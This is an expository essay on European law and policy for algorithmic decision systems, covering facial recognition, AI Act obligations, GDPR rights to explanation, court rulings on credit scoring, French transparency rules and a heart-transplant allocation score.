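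The case against a complete ban is that some uses of facial recognition are much less dangerous than others. A border gate that compares a traveller with their own passport photo poses less danger than cameras searching a crowd. Christakis and colleagues warn that a broad ban on biometric recognition in public spaces would probably also prohibit systems that people choose to use for access or payment. Castelluccia and Le Métayer add that human camera operators commit abuses too, and that automation might leave a better record of abuses. They argue that if monitoring the images in any way is disproportionate, the objection should be to the cameras themselves.

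In *Reconnaissance faciale*, Maurel (2022) proposes that the law prohibit facial recognition except where it is strictly necessary. He was responding to a French Senate report that recommended trials in public spaces. Maurel argues that France should first ask whether it needs the technology at all, and should be willing to answer no. The purpose test does not quite address this question, because it starts with a project that someone has already proposed.

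The four tests can show why a particular project is a bad idea, but they cannot settle whether a ban is justified. Systems that each add only a little surveillance may together make anonymity impossible. Someone who expects that result has good reason to want a general rule, even if many projects would pass the tests.

### Gradual extension

The authors take the risk of extension seriously and give a French example. France created its national DNA database in 1998 for people convicted of extremely serious crimes. After successive extensions, it held nearly three million profiles by 2018. People tend to accept such changes when they are gradual, because the benefits are immediate and the harms are vague.

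The 2022 study contains a better test of whether case-by-case assessment can stop this. Grenoble legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Karine Bannelier worked on it with Castelluccia and Le Métayer. They planned six reports and a detailed analysis of 25 cases from the EU and the United Kingdom. They wanted to replace general arguments about "facial recognition" with a map of its separate uses: authentication, searches for one person, large-scale matching, tracking, and face analysis, which infers characteristics instead of identity.

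Their report on access control examines seven cases. Regulators often accepted convenience as a reason for using facial recognition if people could choose another route. CNIL allowed a trial at Lyon airport in which passengers could use their faces to check in, pass security and board. But it refused to extend the system to the passenger lounge, where it thought automated kiosks would be enough. It warned that using facial recognition at every stage of the journey, including the optional ones, would get people used to it. CNIL decided this in May 2020, before Castelluccia joined it in August 2021.

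Case-by-case assessment can stop an extension if the operator has to return for approval and a regulator is willing to refuse. It is less reliable across borders. Star Alliance, an airline group, announced it would gradually extend a very similar system in Germany, including to lounges. Christakis and colleagues found no published position from the German authorities.

Comparing a new system with the existing situation creates another difficulty. Once railway stations have the gates, an assessment of gates on buses uses a baseline in which people already show their faces to travel, so each further step looks small. Assessors could reduce this problem by also comparing every extension with the situation before the first system. The 2020 method includes the questions of where to draw a red line and how to enforce it, but leaves assessors to answer them.

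Trials can also lead to permanent use. Castelluccia and Le Métayer wanted them to be short, with objectives and success criteria fixed in advance and an independent body to validate them. They cited a 2019 test at the Nice carnival as a perfect example of what to avoid. Maurel adds that operators should be able to remove the equipment and destroy all the data afterwards.

### Who should carry out the assessment

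Under the 2020 method, the operator must justify its proposal, but others help to judge it. Technical experts describe the system and evaluate alternatives. Citizens help to identify and weigh its effects through public consultations or consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary people questions experts and reaches a joint view. An official body would define the standard procedure, and an independent body would oversee the system once it was running.

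This division of work is sensible, but the authors do not specify who decides when the participants disagree. They observe that many disputes come from different assumptions about who might misuse a system. Opponents of city cameras often distrust the city itself, while city officials worry about criminals. If the city made the final decision, it would be judging its own trustworthiness.

Secrecy makes outside participation harder. Christakis and colleagues found a serious lack of information about DPIAs and about how well the systems worked. They recommended that operators publish information on both, as far as trade secrets allow. The 2019 complaint was also about assessments that outsiders could not read.

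### What the AI Act requires

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits the use of live facial recognition for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with three groups of exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
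- finding suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. In urgent cases, police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. In all cases, they may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. These conditions resemble a purpose test that lawmakers have completed in advance. Campaigners get a general rule, but its exceptions still allow the infrastructure that Hartzog wants to prevent.

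The prohibition does not cover police searches of recorded images, which the Act treats as high-risk but allows under conditions. ActuIA, a news site, reported in 2021 that police in 11 EU countries already used facial recognition for such searches. The prohibition also does not cover shops that scan their customers for their own purposes, though the GDPR restricts this. Castelluccia and Le Métayer had warned about such a gap in 2020, citing San Francisco, where the police could not use facial recognition to find a gunman but a shopkeeper could use it to study customers.

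Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for many high-risk systems. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies providing public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank that replaced its points formula with a neural network would therefore have to carry out an assessment. Article 27 generally does not cover private employers that use recruitment software, although the 2019 proposal would have.

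The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be harmed, how people will supervise the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It does not have to compare alternatives or show that the system is worth using. The Act encourages but does not require organisations to consult affected groups and independent experts.

Article 27 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems of this kind by up to 16 months. Article 5 separately requires police to complete the assessment before they use live facial recognition.

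The organisation sends its results to a regulator, and public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database. This is more publicity than the GDPR requires for a DPIA, but entries for police systems go into a section the public cannot see.

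## Explaining and contesting automated decisions in law, 2019 to 2026

An impact assessment takes place before anyone uses a system. People it then turns down for a loan or a university place need an explanation and a way to object. In 2019 lawyers disagreed about whether European law gave people a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice has since confirmed that it does when a decision is fully automated, but people cannot tell from an explanation alone whether the decision was right.

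### The dispute over Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

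In 2017 the legal and ethics scholars Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR does not give people a right to have a particular decision explained. As Castelluccia and Le Métayer summarise their argument, the word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which guides interpretation of the law but is not binding. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, before there is any decision to explain. Wachter and her colleagues accepted that courts might one day interpret the text as granting a fuller right.

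Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information about a decision's logic can hardly be "meaningful" unless it explains something. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé also defended the right. Castelluccia and Le Métayer agreed with them and added that a right to contest a decision would be pointless without a right to learn the reasons for that decision.

They were less sure that the right would have much effect. Wachter and her colleagues had noticed that a company could avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommended, then claiming that the decision was not "solely" automated. German court cases under a similar rule in an earlier directive supported this fear. Malgieri and Comandé thought that token human involvement should not count. The EU's data protection authorities took a similar view in guidelines of October 2017, which require a reviewer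 with the authority and competence to change the decision. The authorities found it hard to say how serious the effects must be. Their examples of automated credit decisions ranged from a two-hour bicycle rental to a mortgage.

### France's broader rules

For public bodies, France's 2016 Law for a Digital Republic avoids the loophole by covering decisions made about a person on the basis of an algorithm even if an official has the final word. The administration must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, provide its rules and main features. A decree adds that this information must be intelligible and include the criteria and their weight in the person's case. Online platforms have lighter duties, such as disclosing the main criteria for ranking results and whether payment influenced them.

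The idea was older than the law's supporters suggested. *Journée sur les algorithmes d'aide à la décision publique* (Réveillère, 2023) collects the contributions to a conference held in Bordeaux the previous October. There, the law professor Noé Wagener pointed out that France's 1978 data protection law had let everyone "know and contest" the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The right applied to companies as well as public bodies, whether or not personal data was involved. In 1986 CNIL relied on it to require two local authorities to publish the scales their software used to help allocate welfare and social housing.

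CNIL relied on the provision less and less during the 1990s, and a 2004 reform restricted it to personal data and to decisions with legal effects. Wagener therefore regards the 2016 law as a partial recovery. The 2016 law has many exceptions, and he reports that administrations now rely heavily on the one for the security of their computer systems.

Caroline Gabez represented CADA, the commission that gives opinions on access to official documents. She told the conference that CADA receives very few cases about the transparency provisions, and that the lack of a penalty limits their practical effect. Castelluccia and Le Métayer wanted to avoid this weakness by making sanctions part of accountability.

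Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions, shows how uneven the rules are. The ministry published its source code in May 2018. But the universities rank the applicants, sometimes with spreadsheets known as "local algorithms", which a special provision protects from disclosure. Applicants can ask only what the criteria were, how the university examined their application and what the educational reasons for the decision were. The Council of State confirmed this in June 2019. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council also upheld the provision, but required universities to publish their criteria after each admissions round and state how far they had used algorithms.

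Publishing the national code did not make people trust it. Max Dauchet, a member of the platform's ethics committee, said that surveys for the ministry tended to show declining confidence. In his view, people need to understand algorithms well to benefit from this kind of transparency.

### Trade secrets and the Loomis case

A private company can often refuse to disclose anything by claiming a trade secret. Castelluccia and Le Métayer considered trade secrecy the main legal obstacle to transparency, because patents are public and copyright in a program does not prevent anyone from explaining it.

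Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS score, whose weights the company kept secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court found no violation of his right to due process. Judges could consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and the reports they received had to include a written warning about its limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in force without endorsing it. Castelluccia and Le Métayer incorrectly write that it confirmed the decision.

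The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases. Companies already share secrets with business partners and regulators under a duty of confidentiality, and a court can impose the same duty on the parties to a trial. Castelluccia and Le Métayer similarly distinguished controlled disclosure from publication. They saw no reason to make a spam filter's producer publish its code, but thought it unacceptable that nobody could audit a system used for sentencing or medical diagnosis. If only an auditor bound by confidentiality sees the code, competitors learn nothing, so the company has a much weaker argument for secrecy when someone's right to a fair hearing is at stake.

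Controlled disclosure protects defendants only if they benefit from what the auditor learns. Under Wexler's proposal, the defence could examine and contest the evidence. Even if a confidential audit had established that COMPAS worked as designed, Loomis would still have been unable to dispute the weight it gave to his circumstances. In *Algorithmic Decision Systems in the Health and Justice Sectors*, Desmoulin-Canselier and Le Métayer (2018) had already argued for combining expert certification with explanations as complementary protections.

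### Two rulings on credit scores

Secrecy was also common in European credit scoring. Wachter and her colleagues had found that German courts let people learn which factors a credit agency used, but not their weights. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, took this position when a person who had been refused a bank loan asked how it had calculated the score. It described its method in general terms but withheld the details. It also argued that the banks made the decisions and it only supplied the scores.

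In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise neither company would have to explain anything, since the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have made the decision. LINC, the digital laboratory of the French regulator CNIL, notes in *Believing or doubting* that a bank employee formally made the lending decision. The ruling therefore closes much of the loophole that worried Wachter and her colleagues. National courts must still decide how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the ruling to apply, and a bank that really weighs the score against other evidence may remain outside Article 22.

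The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated the customer a poor risk and would not properly explain its reasoning. In February 2025 the Court ruled that the GDPR's right of access includes "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a system reached its result. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data.

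Sending the customer a complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that the company could instead show how much the result would have changed with different personal data. The bank in the earlier example could do this by telling the applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had not recently moved.

The Court also adopted a form of controlled disclosure. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a general rule that trade secrets prevail. Castelluccia and Le Métayer proposed something similar, but the Court usefully allows an individual's request to trigger the review.

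The rulings largely settle the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles, but they do not specify what engineers should build. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) points out that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act contain no guidelines for turning their provisions on explanation into system requirements. The Court's advice to show the effect of different data helps, but a company could still choose an accurate example that is of little use to the customer.

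In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would begin with the conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of the right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The second change matters more in practice because it would remove one of the main arguments against automating routine decisions about customers.

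### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers many decisions that Article 22 does not. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a human makes the decision. People affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk list includes many systems used in recruitment, education, credit and public benefits. Article 86 excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure, and other laws can create further exceptions.

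The right is also narrower than the 2019 report's approach because it covers only AI systems. The bank's neural network would qualify, but its original points formula might not. Article 86 also contains no right to contest the decision, so people have to rely on the GDPR or other laws, such as those against discrimination.

Article 86's right to an explanation was originally due to start on the same date as the Act's impact assessments. The proposed delay would also postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and without those rules the right would cover few decisions.

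### From explanation to justification

Henin began his doctorate by studying explanations, then moved on to how people could challenge a result. In July 2020, he and Le Métayer presented IBEX, a tool that produces explanations interactively, at *Atelier AMI IA 2 #3*, a French government workshop. The workshop slides illustrate why one explanation cannot suit everyone. Asked why a car is red, someone might answer that it reflects light with a wavelength of 655 nanometres, that somebody painted it red, or that nobody painted it blue. *A Multi-layered Approach for Tailored Black-Box Explanations* (Henin and Le Métayer, 2021) describes a method that starts by letting people express what they need.

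Henin and Le Métayer distinguished explaining an algorithmic decision from justifying it in two papers, *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* and *Beyond explainability*. An explanation helps someone understand a result or a system, but it can be correct without giving a reason why the result should be what it is. A justification is meant to convince them that the result is good. It needs a norm, meaning a standard for good decisions that is independent of the system, and evidence that the norm supports the decision in this case. A challenge has the same structure but is meant to show that the decision is bad. Henin and Le Métayer built a prototype and applied it to credit decisions.

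In the example of the refused loan, the bank could appeal to the norm that lenders should avoid loans people are unlikely to repay, and the applicant could appeal to the law against indirect discrimination. The evidence might support both if recent movers default more often but the rule on moving also excludes members of an ethnic minority at a much higher rate than other applicants. Someone would then have to decide which norm takes priority.

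*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) accepts the idea of building on norms and justifications but considers the framework hard to implement. An organisation would have to write all its norms in formal logic and rank the strength of every kind of argument. Few organisations have rules that complete, and anti-discrimination law often depends on judgements about what is proportionate.

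At the Bordeaux conference, Claire Mathieu, a computer scientist who helped design Parcoursup, described a real conflict of norms. The law sets a minimum share of offers for applicants with scholarships and a maximum share for applicants from outside the area. If a course must make at least 10 per cent of its offers to scholarship holders and at most 5 per cent to outsiders, it cannot obey both rules when all the scholarship holders come from outside the area. Mathieu and her colleagues declined to choose between the rules and referred the question to the legislators, who gave priority to the scholarship rule. The designers could then write a consistent algorithm. The episode supports the argument for explicit norms, though it involved only two rules and legislators who were willing to answer.

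*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* also distinguishes contesting a decision from "recourse", where people accept that the decision was correct and want to know how to get a better one. Telling the refused borrower how far to reduce debt is good advice for recourse, but it gives no ground for saying that the bank was wrong. The explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case has the same limitation, although it may expose a factor worth challenging. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between explanations and justifications and apply it to French university admissions.

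### Allocating hearts for transplant

Henin also studied a system that helps decide which patients receive a donated heart. Until 2018 France offered hearts first to patients at immediate risk of death, then to transplant teams, starting with those nearest the donor. According to Réveillère's account of the conference, teams allocated half the hearts by their own local rules, and patients without priority were more likely to die while waiting. The Agence de la biomédecine, the public body responsible, worked with the transplant teams on an algorithm that ranks every candidate in the country.

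The agency's *Guide du score cœur* (2023) requires allocation to be fair, efficient, transparent and realistic about transport and surgery. The score runs from 0 to 1151, according to *Veno-Arterial Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation as a Bridge to Heart Transplant*. It starts from the patient's risk of dying on the waiting list, which depends on four things: whether a machine is temporarily doing the work of the heart and lungs, a blood marker of heart strain, kidney function, and bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble. The algorithm multiplies each by a coefficient and adds the results. A separate rule gives points to some patients whose prognosis the model predicts inaccurately. For example, complications with a long-term implanted heart pump can bring 900 points.

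The algorithm then adjusts for the age difference between donor and patient and for travel time. It also filters out unsuitable matches by blood group, body size and the risk that the transplant will fail.

Henin and three colleagues from the agency analysed how the score worked between January 2018 and December 2020. For each component, they compared the average points of the candidates ranked first with that of everyone else on the list, and expressed the gap in standard deviations to make the components comparable. Medical urgency mattered most, followed by the match between donor and patient, geography and the risk of failure.

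They also tested for unequal treatment by changing one characteristic at a time. To find the average score for women, for instance, they recorded every patient as female and recalculated the scores. Sex, blood group and the cause of heart failure made little difference. Children scored much higher than adults, which the team had expected from the rules on matching ages.

That explains the children's advantage but does not justify it. Justifying it would require showing that favouring children serves one of the agency's aims, perhaps because they stand to gain more years of life. The result for sex is also weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. Changing the recorded sex does not change a patient's height or weight, so the test could miss a disadvantage that the body-size filter causes for women. Comparing who received hearts and how long they waited would be a better check.

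The agency evaluates the algorithm regularly and had changed it twice by the time of the conference, both times to adjust the ranking of patients on mechanical support. Doctors helped design the system and accepted it. Henin and his colleagues described patients' acceptance as more implicit than explicit, so the project provides little evidence about whether people on the waiting list could use a justification to challenge their place.

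### Who should enforce the rules

Castelluccia and Le Métayer advised Parliament not to legislate in haste. They wanted new rules only after experts understood the problem, the public had debated it and someone had shown that existing law was insufficient. But they saw possible gaps, including liability for driverless cars and transparency for systems used by judges and doctors.

Castelluccia and Le Métayer wanted to separate advice from enforcement. Ethics committees would organise debate and publish recommendations across all sectors. Accreditation, certification and oversight bodies would each work in one sector, and the oversight bodies could impose sanctions. They considered the American lawyer Andrew Tutt's proposal for a single agency modelled on the US drug regulator, but preferred specialised bodies that shared technical experts.

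The Nottingham team's study, which Parliament published in April 2019, gave more weight to a central regulator. The regulator would classify systems by the harm they could cause, investigate suspected abuses and advise other regulators. Impact assessments would be compulsory for the most dangerous private systems. Companies running intermediate-risk systems would face greater liability for harm, but could reduce that liability by obtaining certification.

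The AI Act combines parts of both designs. It classifies systems by risk, as the Nottingham team wanted, but leaves most supervision of high-risk systems to national authorities, often organised by sector. Financial regulators generally supervise banks' systems, and data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies supervise many of the systems used by the police and courts. A European board coordinates the national authorities, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Separate panels of scientists and stakeholders advise but cannot impose fines.

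National authorities can examine a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can also demand the source code if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. The 2019 report had called for these powers. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to an authority, and companies that violate the main duties for high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. These fines do not apply to breaches of Article 86 of the Act, so the penalty for refusing someone an explanation depends on national law.
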